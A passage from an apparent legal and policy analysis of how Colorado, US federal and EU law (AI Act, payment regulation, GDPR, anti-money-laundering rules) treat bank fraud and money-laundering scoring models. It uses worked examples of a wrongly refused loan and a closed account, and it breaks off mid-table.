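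The 2026 Act has no such clause for banks, although it treats insurers subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms as compliant. Creditors get a smaller concession, which Holland & Knight (2026) lists among the accommodations that were absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 Act. A lender that must send a federal refusal notice can use it for Colorado as well, if it contains what Colorado requires. Under the August draft, the federal notice would replace Colorado's description of the decision and its reasons, but the lender would have to add how to get information about the system and use the new rights. A person refused a loan could therefore learn less about their score than a person whose card debt the bank sends to collections, because a collections decision usually brings no federal notice to replace Colorado's description.

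### The federal duty to give reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

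The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, addressed machine learning in May 2022, confirming that lenders owe specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). In September 2023 it said that lenders may not follow the common practice of ticking the nearest reason on its sample refusal form when the listed reasons do not accurately describe why the model refused the applicant (CFPB, 2023).

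In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular among them, and the law firm WBK says they include multiple items on refusals by AI or complex credit models. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that acting director Russell Vought called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but wrote that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

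Lenders must still explain a refusal of credit, because the circulars only interpreted a regulation that the bureau has left in place. They no longer have an official statement that complexity is no excuse, but the regulation never allowed that excuse. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three major changes that the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) identifies concerns refusal notices.

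One change does affect fraud models. The bureau removed the parts of the regulation that supported liability for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. It received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Brad Lipton, a former senior official at the bureau, calls the rule "an open invitation" to discriminate, while the bureau argues that the statute never allowed tests based on effects, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reports. If a lender's fraud model wrongly flags people born abroad three times as often as others, each of them is still entitled to reasons for a refusal, but it is now harder to challenge the pattern under federal credit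 law. Colorado removed its own duty to look for such patterns three weeks after the bureau finished its rule.

### An applicant rejected by a fraud score

Suppose a nurse who moved to Denver from Manila eight months ago applies online to a bank for a $12,000 car loan. Her income and credit record would qualify her for the loan. Before the bank considers them, it sends her details to a vendor whose model estimates the risk that an applicant is using a false identity. Scores run from 0 to 1,000, with an average of 200, and the bank rejects anyone who scores 800 or above. The nurse scores 870. An interpretability tool divides the 670 points above the average among four signals.

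| Signal | Points added | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 250 | 620 |
| Laptop used for other people's applications | 220 | 650 |
| New phone number | 140 | 730 |
| Address missing from the vendor's records | 60 | 810 |

The signals all have innocent explanations. She is new to the country and shares a laptop with two other nurses.

Federal law treats the bank's decision as a refusal of credit, so the bank must explain it. Regulation B has no general exception for suspected fraud. It does have an exception for loans that the law forbids, and a bank might try to rely on it because federal rules require procedures for customers whose identity the bank cannot verify. But a high score is only a suspicion, and this bank never tried to verify her identity by asking for her passport.

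The bank must explain a refusal of credit even if a vendor built the model. A 2022 legal commentary on JD Supra said that lenders using third-party models are not absolved of their duties. If the vendor returns only a number, such as 870, the bank cannot write a proper notice, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to provide the reasons as well.

The bureau's sample form has a box for being unable to verify an applicant's residence, but none for a shared laptop or a suspicious identity. If a clerk ticks the residence box, the notice will list the only signal in the table that made no difference by itself. The nurse might spend a week collecting proof of address, apply again and score 810. An accurate notice would list her short credit history and the device she used to apply.

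Even that notice depends on how the tool divides the points among signals. New arrivals tend to have both a short credit history and a new phone number, and another method could divide the points between those two signals differently. The lender should test its method before relying on it.

A fraud team would object that a thief who reads the accurate notice will know to use a different laptop next time. But the regulation's official commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "information about the device used to apply" may be enough. The bank can also treat the application as incomplete and ask for more evidence of identity before it decides. This is better for the nurse because she may get the loan, and it takes staff a few minutes.

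If the bank sends a useless notice, the nurse can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but she would first have to suspect that the notice was wrong.

Colorado's law probably gives her nothing extra. A loan is a covered service, but the bank used the score to prevent fraud, and the Act's fraud exception expressly includes identity verification. Her lawyer could argue that the exception covers the screening but not the later refusal of the loan, and that the separate clause protecting fraud secrets would have little purpose if the Act already excluded every decision based on a fraud score. This argument is reasonable, but the bank's reading is more natural. The secrecy clause would still have a purpose where a bank mixes fraud signals with ordinary credit data.

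If the bank uses the fraud score as one of fifty inputs to its credit model, the Act applies because that model makes a lending decision. The nurse could then learn the vendor's name, correct her missing address and ask for a person to look at her passport. A bank that wants fewer duties therefore has a reason to keep its fraud check separate and let it reject people outright, although this is harsher on honest applicants than a score that other evidence can outweigh.

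The federal duty also has limits. If the bank had used the same score to deny her a checking account instead of a loan, Regulation B would not have applied, because a deposit account is not credit. Regulation B also generally does not cover a card payment that the bank declines at the till. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to notify anyone it turns down because of a consumer report, but some identity-checking vendors say their products are not consumer reports.

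### Should banks be exempt?

Lenders say Colorado's AI law adds a second set of rules to those they already follow. The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for consumer lenders, calls the law "substantially broader than analogous frameworks" in its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026). In October, banking groups and others told the attorney general that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

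The best argument for exempting banks is that their examiners can already read a model's file and order changes without going to court, which an attorney general's office with two-fifths of a staff position for this work cannot do. Two authorities might also give a bank conflicting instructions about the same model. Colorado has already accepted this reasoning for insurers.

Consumer advocates want stronger rules. The privacy group EPIC reports that it submitted joint comments calling for them with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and that one of its lawyers testified at the public hearing. Critics of an exemption can reply that examiners check something else, since the federal model guidance does not address how many honest customers a model turns away. Nobody outside the bank sees what the examiner found. Many consumer lenders are not banks,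 so bank supervisors do not examine them.

The complaint about duplication is strongest for refused loans, because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons and examiners check the notices. Colorado has mostly conceded this point by accepting the federal notice. The complaint is much weaker for closed checking accounts, because Regulation B doesn't require banks to give reasons for closing them.

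## The EU AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, excepted fraud detection from its list of high-risk AI systems in 2024, two years before Colorado broadened its own exception. The Act sets demanding duties for software that estimates whether a person will repay a loan, but those duties do not apply to software that estimates whether the person is a fraudster, even if the result is the same refusal.

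### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It permits high-risk systems under strict conditions, and it requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. It does not regulate most other software.

The EU AI Act bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. According to a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, the ban does not affect software that looks for fraud by companies in suspicious transactions. A bank would risk breaking the ban if its money-laundering score relied only on customers' age, nationality and occupation. The risk is lower for a score that starts from suspicious payments.

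A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, but only the specific uses listed under each area count.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider. A provider must manage the model's risks throughout its life, use relevant and representative training data, and look for biases. It must also document the design, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. For a credit model, the provider checks all this without an outside inspector, then registers the model in an EU database. A provider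 that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The company that uses the system, called the deployer, also has duties. A bank must monitor its credit model, tell applicants that the model plays a part in decisions about them, and assign trained people to oversee it. Before first using the model, the bank must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

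If similar duties applied to fraud models, the provider of a model like OCBC's would have to justify its unrepresentative training data and would have a strong reason to measure how often the model flags honest older people.

### One clause and two recitals

Point 5(b) of Annex III lists systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". According to Recital 58, credit-scoring systems are listed because they can determine whether someone gets money, housing, electricity or a telephone contract, and because they can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

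The same recital says that systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, and it treats the models banks use to calculate their capital in the same way. This wording is narrower than the annex in one respect, because the annex does not require any EU law to provide for the fraud check. EU law clearly provides for checks on payments, but it is harder to find an EU law that requires a lender to look for lies in a loan application. A lender can probably rely on the exception anyway, because the annex is binding and a recital only helps to interpret it.

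In another respect, the recital is wider than the annex. Under the recital, fraud systems should not be high-risk under the Act at all, whereas the annex excludes them only from its entry on credit. For example, a bank's call centre might use software that infers fear or stress from callers' voices to spot scam victims. Emotion recognition has its own entry in Annex III, with no exception for fraud, so the bank would be unwise to rely on the recital for this software.

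Annex III lists several police uses of AI as high-risk, including profiling people during an investigation. Under Recital 59, financial-intelligence units, which receive banks' suspicious activity reports, should not count as law enforcement for this list when they analyse information under anti-money-laundering law as an administrative task. A suspicion can therefore pass from a bank's model to the unit's model without either being high-risk, while a police force that profiles the same person would be using a high-risk system.

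The annex covers private companies that act "on behalf of" law enforcement, but a bank monitoring its customers probably falls outside that phrase. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the phrase refers to work that a public authority outsources, whereas a bank monitors customers because the law imposes that duty on the bank itself.

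### Why EU law wants banks to look for fraud

EU payment law already requires the monitoring that the exception covers. Since September 2019, technical standards under the second Payment Services Directive have required payment firms to monitor transactions for unauthorised or fraudulent payments. Firms must consider at least stolen login details, the payment amount, known fraud methods, signs of malware and unusual use of the customer's device.

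The standards also give firms a reason to improve their fraud detection. A customer paying online normally has to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. A firm may skip this step for payments that its risk analysis rates as safe, as long as its overall fraud rate stays within a limit. For online card payments, that limit is 0.13% for payments up to €100 and 0.01% for payments up to €500. Shops lose fewer sales when checkout is easy, so a better fraud model is worth money to the firm.

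Banks also have to cover many payments that customers never authorised. In *Payment services* (October 2026), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a Polish customer who typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her at once and could try to recover the money afterwards if it proved gross negligence. A bank can withhold an immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities.

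Customers still bear much of the loss when a fraudster persuades them to make a payment. Irish payment providers recorded €112.7 million in fraud losses in 2025, of which their customers bore €84 million, about three-quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

### The new Payment Services Regulation

A new regulation would move more of this loss to banks. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would then apply to banks 21 months after it enters into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026), which would be about the autumn of 2028.

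The compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would require the payer's bank to check every payment for fraud before sending it, and the recipient's bank to check it before releasing the money. A bank that skipped the check would be liable if the payer lost money. The payer's bank would also have to refund the payment if it could not show the payer that both banks had done their checks. It would need evidence of this from the recipient's bank, a competitor that might be in another country.

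Instant payments in euros must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for an employee to review them. The regulation that sets this limit does not require machine learning, but a bank that has to assess every instant payment before sending it has little choice except to use software.

Banks would also have to refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank through its usual channels, for example by faking its phone number. The Portugal Brief points out that this would not help people deceived by a false relative, police officer or investment adviser. René Repasi, who negotiated the regulation for the European Parliament, said in its *Payment services deal* that banks would have to "share more of the burden" if they failed to do their part.

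The regulation would be more favorable to banks than the October judgment in one respect, because a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence could delay a refund and investigate for up to 15 business days.

Liability changes which payments a bank wants to stop. Suppose a model gives a €2,000 transfer a 2% chance of being a bank-impersonation scam, and stopping it to call the customer costs the bank €15. If the victim bears the loss, the bank saves nothing by stopping the transfer. If the bank must refund the victim, letting such transfers through costs it an average of €40 each, so it will stop them, even though about 98 in every 100 are legitimate.

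The duty to monitor is also fairly easy to meet, because liability depends on whether the bank checked the payment, and the compromise text does not say how good the check must be. A bank with a poor model could meet the duty by showing that it scored the payment 0.1 and let it through. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes technical rules for banks, must draft technical requirements for monitoring within a year of the regulation's entry into force. Unless those requirements set a quality standard, the refund for impersonation scams will give banks a stronger reason to improve their models than the duty to monitor will, because they must pay it even if they ran their checks.

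### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and invited comments. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

The European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations. The fraud exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main intended use. The Commission's typical example is a tool that finds forged identity cards, payslips or bank statements. Such a tool remains outside the high-risk list even if a lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness.

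The word "willingness" in the Commission's definition of creditworthiness makes it hard to separate fraud detection from credit scoring. Some fraudsters borrow under their own names and never intend to repay, which bankers call first-party fraud. Lenders often look for it by training a model on past loans where the borrower missed the first payment. Those borrowers include people who lost their jobs as well as people who were dishonest. Even if the lender calls the model fraud detection, it has learned to predict who will not pay, which is close to that definition of creditworthiness. An authority would have to examine the training labels, not just the product's name, to apply the main-purpose test properly.

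The Commission's draft says the fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering (AML) systems, because other EU laws regulate them and they are "not related to financial fraud". These systems are still outside the high-risk list as long as they do not assess creditworthiness. An AML system could become high-risk if it were functionally linked to credit assessment and intended for that purpose.

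The statement that money laundering has nothing to do with financial fraud is hard to defend. A recital in the payment regulation's compromise text, dated a month earlier, says that fraud is a source of criminal money under the EU's AML rules, so a bank that suspects a fraudulent payment may have to report it as suspicious. A model that finds money mules helps detect both fraud and money laundering. It is outside the high-risk list whether it is classed as an AML system or a fraud system, but the classification matters once somebody connects it to lending. If it is an AML system, a second purpose of assessing credit can make it high-risk. If it is a fraud system, it might keep its exception as long as fraud remains the main purpose, which gives its vendor a good reason to call it a fraud tool.

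The test for the fraud exception is also more lenient than the Commission's approach to other mixed uses. A credit score used for access to essential services is high-risk even if it also has other uses, and so is a system that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the price of a loan. The Commission could remove the inconsistency by saying that a fraud system loses its exception if its provider also intends it to assess creditworthiness.

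Two other passages limit how banks can avoid the list. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Banks also cannot avoid the list by splitting a system into modules, because the Commission treats modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, including when AI agents pass work to each other. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never one that profiles people, as nearly every credit-scoring system does.

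### Four systems

The table applies the draft guidelines to four systems that a European bank might use.

| System | High-risk under point 5(b)? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud score | No | It judges payments, not whether the customer can repay |
| AML customer-risk score | No, unless linked to credit assessment | It does not assess creditworthiness |
| Fraud score reused in lending | The fraud tool probably not, the credit model yes | A fraud tool's output may feed a credit assessment |
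| Combined fraud, AML and credit product | Almost certainly | One of its purposes is to assess credit |

The card-fraud score hardly needs the exception, because a model that blocks a stolen credit card does not assess the cardholder's ability to pay. But the payment regulation would also let a bank block a card with a credit line when there is a significantly increased risk that the customer cannot pay. A model that blocks cards for that reason does assess creditworthiness and would probably be high-risk, even though the customer would see the same declined card in both cases.

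An AML customer-risk score might rate each new customer from 1 to 10 by occupation, country and expected payments, and the bank might refuse anyone above 8. The Commission counts a bank account as an essential private service, and losing it can do the kind of harm that recital 58 describes. But the entry in the annex covers models that assess creditworthiness, and this score predicts crime. A bank can therefore refuse a person an essential service based on a model that is not high-risk under the Act.

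The fraud score reused in lending is the hardest of the four cases. Suppose the Denver nurse's bank operated in Ireland. If the vendor's identity-fraud score rejected her before anyone looked at her income, the bank would have no high-risk duties. If the bank used the score as one of fifty inputs to its credit model, the credit model would be high-risk, and the bank would have to examine the fraud score as part of its data. On the Commission's reading, the vendor's tool would stay outside the high-risk list, though the passage about split systems suggests otherwise if the tool and the credit model are configured to work together. The best way to reconcile the passages is to place no high-risk duties on the vendor and to assess everything the bank uses for the lending decision as a whole.

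Under the Act, a company also takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A bank that bought a fraud score and started using it to set credit limits would take on the vendor's duties, probably without having the vendor's training data or documentation.

A vendor might sell a combined account-opening package that checks identity documents, rates the money-laundering risk and estimates whether the customer can repay an overdraft, then returns one answer, "accept" or "refuse". The overdraft estimate is a credit assessment, and the package has no separate fraud decision that anyone could test, which weakens any argument the vendor could make that fraud detection is the main purpose. If the vendor sold the three checks separately, each with its own answer, only the credit check would clearly be high-risk. The bank would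 also know which check had failed, which would help the customer.

Under the EU AI Act, as under the Colorado law, a bank has fewer duties if its fraud check can reject people by itself than if the check is one of many signals in a credit decision.

### A later start for credit models

None of the high-risk duties apply to credit models yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU adopted an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives missing standards as one reason for the delay. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on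 quality management, only in October 2026.

Banks welcomed the delay, according to the headline of Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The delay has some merit, because a bank that built its compliance around guesses about the standards might have to redo the work. But refused borrowers will wait sixteen months longer than legislators intended for the protection that justified listing credit scores as high-risk. Models already in use when the duties begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank has a reason to launch its next credit model before December 2027.

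The delay also narrows the practical difference between credit and fraud models for now, because neither has to meet the high-risk duties. But banks are already deciding how to connect their fraud, AML and lending software, and a connection that seems harmless in 2026 may make the whole combined system high-risk a year later.

### The checks that remain

A fraud model outside the high-risk list still has to satisfy other laws. The most specific check comes from the payment standards, which require a firm that skips the second identity check for low-risk payments to have its method, model and reported fraud rates audited every year. An external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. The audit provides validation by people who did not build the model, but a firm that never skips the second check does not need one. The audit also focuses on fraud that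 got through, and a model can keep its fraud rate low by blocking many honest payments.

Banking law requires banks to manage model risk as part of their operational risk. It defines model risk as the loss a bank could suffer from decisions based on faulty models. Like the narrower American definition of 2026, this gives little weight to wrongly frozen accounts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to test their technology and control their vendors, mainly to prevent outages and cyberattacks. AML law requires independent audits of a firm's controls. Data-protection law requires accurate data and an assessment of risky processing, and it gives customers a right to contest some automated decisions.

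The EU has no single equivalent of the American model risk guidance. A European supervisor could ask a bank for validation under the general duty to have sound controls, but no common text describes what a good validation file for a fraud model contains.

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with existing EU banking and payment law. For each duty on high-risk systems, it looked for matching rules on matters such as governance, risk management, digital resilience and lending. It found no significant contradictions and concluded that the two sets of rules complement each other, though firms may need some effort to combine them. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA told the Commission in a letter that financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act.

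The EBA compared the AI Act with existing law for creditworthiness checks and credit scoring, because those are the high-risk uses in banking. It found that existing law covers much of what the Act requires for credit models, but this does not show that the same is true for fraud models. Lending has detailed EU rules, including rules on the data a lender may use and on a borrower's right to human intervention, while no comparable rules govern how a lender should judge a person when using a fraud model.

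Banks also appear to apply the general rules loosely to AI. EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) found that 92% of EU banks were using AI, and the rest were testing or discussing it. According to Linklaters, the European Central Bank found only a few examples of banks that effectively applied their data standards to AI models and adjusted those standards to suit the models. A bank that has not done this for its lending models is unlikely to have done it for a fraud score that no AI law covers.

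### Is the exception justified?

Supporters of the exception can argue that fraud detection protects customers directly, since a missed scam can cost someone their savings. It would also be odd for the law to require banks to check every payment while making those checks more expensive. Secrecy is a concern, as it was in Colorado, because the high-risk duties would require an entry in a public register and explanations to the people refused.

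Fraud models also have to change quickly, because an attack like the one in the Coinbase data can be over long before an annual review would detect it. If fraud models were high-risk, they would need a new assessment after each substantial change, and a bank facing such an attack can't wait for one. But this argument for the exception is weaker than it looks, because the Act lets a provider describe planned changes in its first assessment, and those changes do not count as substantial. A bank could describe its weekly retraining in advance, with limits on how far the error rates may move. It would then need a new assessment only for changes outside those limits, such as adding a new kind of personal data.

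Opponents of the exception can argue that a wrongly frozen account can do more harm than a wrongly refused loan. A person refused a loan can usually apply to another lender and still pay the rent from their salary, but a person whose account is frozen may be unable to pay the rent or buy food that week, and the next bank may run similar software. If credit scores are regulated because they control access to essential services, the same reason applies to a fraud or AML score that closes an account.

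The payment regulation would give individual customers some protection. A bank that blocked a card or another payment instrument would have to give the customer specific reasons, unless another law forbade it, and review within two business days whether the block was still justified. A bank could not drop a customer solely because of information from another bank in the new fraud-sharing arrangements, and would have to assess that information itself. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, though, these rules would not require anyone to find out whether the model goes wrong more often for migrants or old people.

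A narrower exception would keep most of the benefits. Legislators could exempt fraud models from the public register and from the duty to explain decisions to suspects, but still require representative data, tests of false-positive rates for different groups, and a person with the power to reverse a freeze. Bank supervisors could check the results confidentially. The cost would be modest for a large bank, which already has the data and staff, but higher for a small payment firm that buys its model from a vendor.

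The Act allows the Commission to add or modify uses in Annex III without a new law, through a delegated act that Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission would first have to show that a use poses at least as great a risk to people's rights as those already listed. Little such evidence exists for wrongly frozen accounts. The fraud statistics that banks must report under the new payment regulation will include the refunds they paid and refused, but the compromise text does not require them to count the legitimate payments they stopped.

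## EU law on automated refusals and account closures

A fraud or money-laundering score outside the AI Act's high-risk list must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR limits the decisions that software may make about people without human involvement. From July 2027, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will add rules on refusing and dropping customers. On paper, these laws give a wrongly flagged customer more protection than American rules do. How much they help in practice depends on whether a human really checks the decision, and on how much a bank can explain without revealing that it has reported the customer.

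### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Closing a bank account would almost certainly qualify too. Declining a card payment that goes through five minutes later probably would not, though blocking the deposit on a house might.

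Customers do not have to claim this right. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition, and a company that wants to take such decisions needs one of three justifications:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and sets suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

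Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The company generally cannot base the decision on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The maximum fine is the higher of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which exceeds the AI Act's penalty for breaching the high-risk duties.

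None of the three justifications suits an automatic account closure. A closure, unlike an instant payment, can wait for an employee to review it, so automation is hardly necessary. Consent must be free, and a customer whose wages arrive in the account cannot freely refuse. The third justification is authorisation by law. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, but a recital cannot authorise anything. A law that orders banks to monitor payments does not necessarily allow them to act on the results without human review.

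### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase any she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

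In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on the score. OQ had complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The German court, which referred the question to the CJEU, had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

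The judges reasoned that people would otherwise have no protection. The agency could say that it had made no decision and so owed no explanation. The bank could accept that it had made the decision but could not explain the score, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

### A vendor's fraud or money-laundering score

The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning does not depend on what a score predicts. Suppose a vendor collects data on devices and identities from forty banks and sells them fraud scores. If one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants who score above 800, the score determines the outcome for nearly all of them, so the vendor has probably made an automated decision by calculating it.

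Privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman likewise concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that credit agencies, not just lenders, must comply with Article 22. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data-protection commissioner applied the court's reasoning to AI on the day of the judgment, noting that companies often use AI systems to prepare decisions, just as they use credit agencies.

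A vendor in this position would have trouble finding a justification, because it has no contract with the applicants, most of whom have never heard of it, and few will have consented. It could argue that the applicant's contract with the bank is enough, since Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" data controller (whoever decides how and why to use the data). Otherwise it needs a law that authorises fraud scoring and protects the people scored.

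The vendor's legal position also depends on how its clients use the score. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how closely banks followed the scores. If a bank uses a fraud score only to decide whom to ask for a passport, and accepts most of those people, the score is advice at that bank, even though the same score would be a decision at a bank that follows it closely. A prudent vendor would therefore ask its clients how often they overrule the score.

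The court set no percentage at which a bank draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that follows 99% of bad scores almost certainly does, and one that follows 60% probably does not. The bank OCBC would be harder to judge if it were in the EU, because its analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts from its money-mule model after investigating them. That agreement could mean that the model is good or that the analysts defer to it.

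Many banks buy software and run it on their own customers' data. The bank is then responsible for both the score and the closure. The SCHUFA judgment adds little here because it deals with cases where one company calculates a score and another relies on it. It matters more for shared scores, including those that a payment system might calculate for its member banks, as in the Project Hertha simulation.

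### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a company must explain

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm objected that this would expose a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019. It then gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough.

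According to the information she received, her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by a second court thought she should get the formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check that information. That court asked the CJEU how much a company has to disclose.

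In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

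The interpretability table for the nurse in Denver, which gave her score without each signal, is close to what they had in mind.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. The CJEU held that a country cannot settle the question in advance, as Austria did with a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Fraud teams that refuse every request on grounds of secrecy therefore take a legal risk, although EU and national laws may restrict access where necessary and proportionate.

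### The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Its *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (European Union, 2024) provides the justification for money-laundering checks that Article 22 lacks, subject to conditions. Banks may make decisions based on automated processes, including profiling, or on processes involving AI systems. The systems may use only data obtained through customer due diligence, meaning the bank's checks on who customers are and what they do with their accounts.

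A bank must also have "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to increase or decrease the checks on one. The same rule covers decisions on one-off transactions for people who are not regular customers. It is meant to ensure that decisions are accurate and appropriate. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion to the authorities.

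Article 76 differs from the GDPR in a way that helps customers. Under the GDPR, a bank that puts a competent person in charge of closures falls outside Article 22, and the customer loses the special right to have the logic explained. Article 76 requires both a human check and an explanation. The check happens in every case, whereas under the GDPR customers usually have to ask for one after an automated decision.

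The clause on increasing or decreasing checks could be expensive to follow. If a model re-rates 1% of a bank's three million customers each month, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each resulting change in checks, the bank needs 5,000 hours of review a month, or more than thirty full-time staff. Banks will be tempted to approve the changes in batches, which would be hard to call meaningful review.

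The list does not include single payments by existing customers. A bank could therefore let software hold a suspicious transfer without human review, though the customer would still have the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. Article 22 would apply if the effect on the customer were serious.

Article 76 also forbids banks to rely on the regulation to process data for commercial purposes. A bank that used its money-laundering score to price loans would therefore risk breaching that rule, whether or not the combined system was high-risk under the AI Act.

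### One closed account

Suppose that in November 2027 a music teacher organises a school trip. Within three weeks, 31 parents each pay €300 into her account, and she sends the €9,300 to a travel company in Croatia. Because the account has many new payers and the money leaves quickly, the bank's model gives her a money-mule score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.8. An analyst reviews the file for four minutes and agrees. The bank files a suspicious activity report and gives her two months' notice that it will close the account.

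The bank is legally responsible for the closure, but the analyst's part in it determines which rules apply. If the analyst could have rejected the alert and seriously considered doing so, a human made the decision, and the bank has met that condition of Article 76. If the bank's records show that analysts approve 98% of such closures, spending a few minutes on each, an authority could conclude that the score determined the outcome. The bank would then have breached Article 76, and probably Article 22.

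In either case, Article 76 entitles the teacher to an explanation of the closure, and the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her data, usually within a month. A useful explanation would be that the payments from 31 new payers and the quick transfer abroad did not fit what the bank knew about her. She could answer with the school's letter and the travel company's invoice.

National laws based on the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported or will report her, or that a money-laundering analysis is under way or may follow. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation keeps this ban. Read literally, the ban prevents the bank from telling her that its money-laundering model flagged her, even though she is entitled to an explanation of a decision that came from that model.

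Article 76 only partly resolves the conflict. Its exception covers the report, not the closure, so a bank should not treat the existence of a report as a reason to explain nothing. The safest way to satisfy both rules is to explain the closure through facts that the customer already knows:

| What the bank might write | Use to the teacher | Risk of tipping off |
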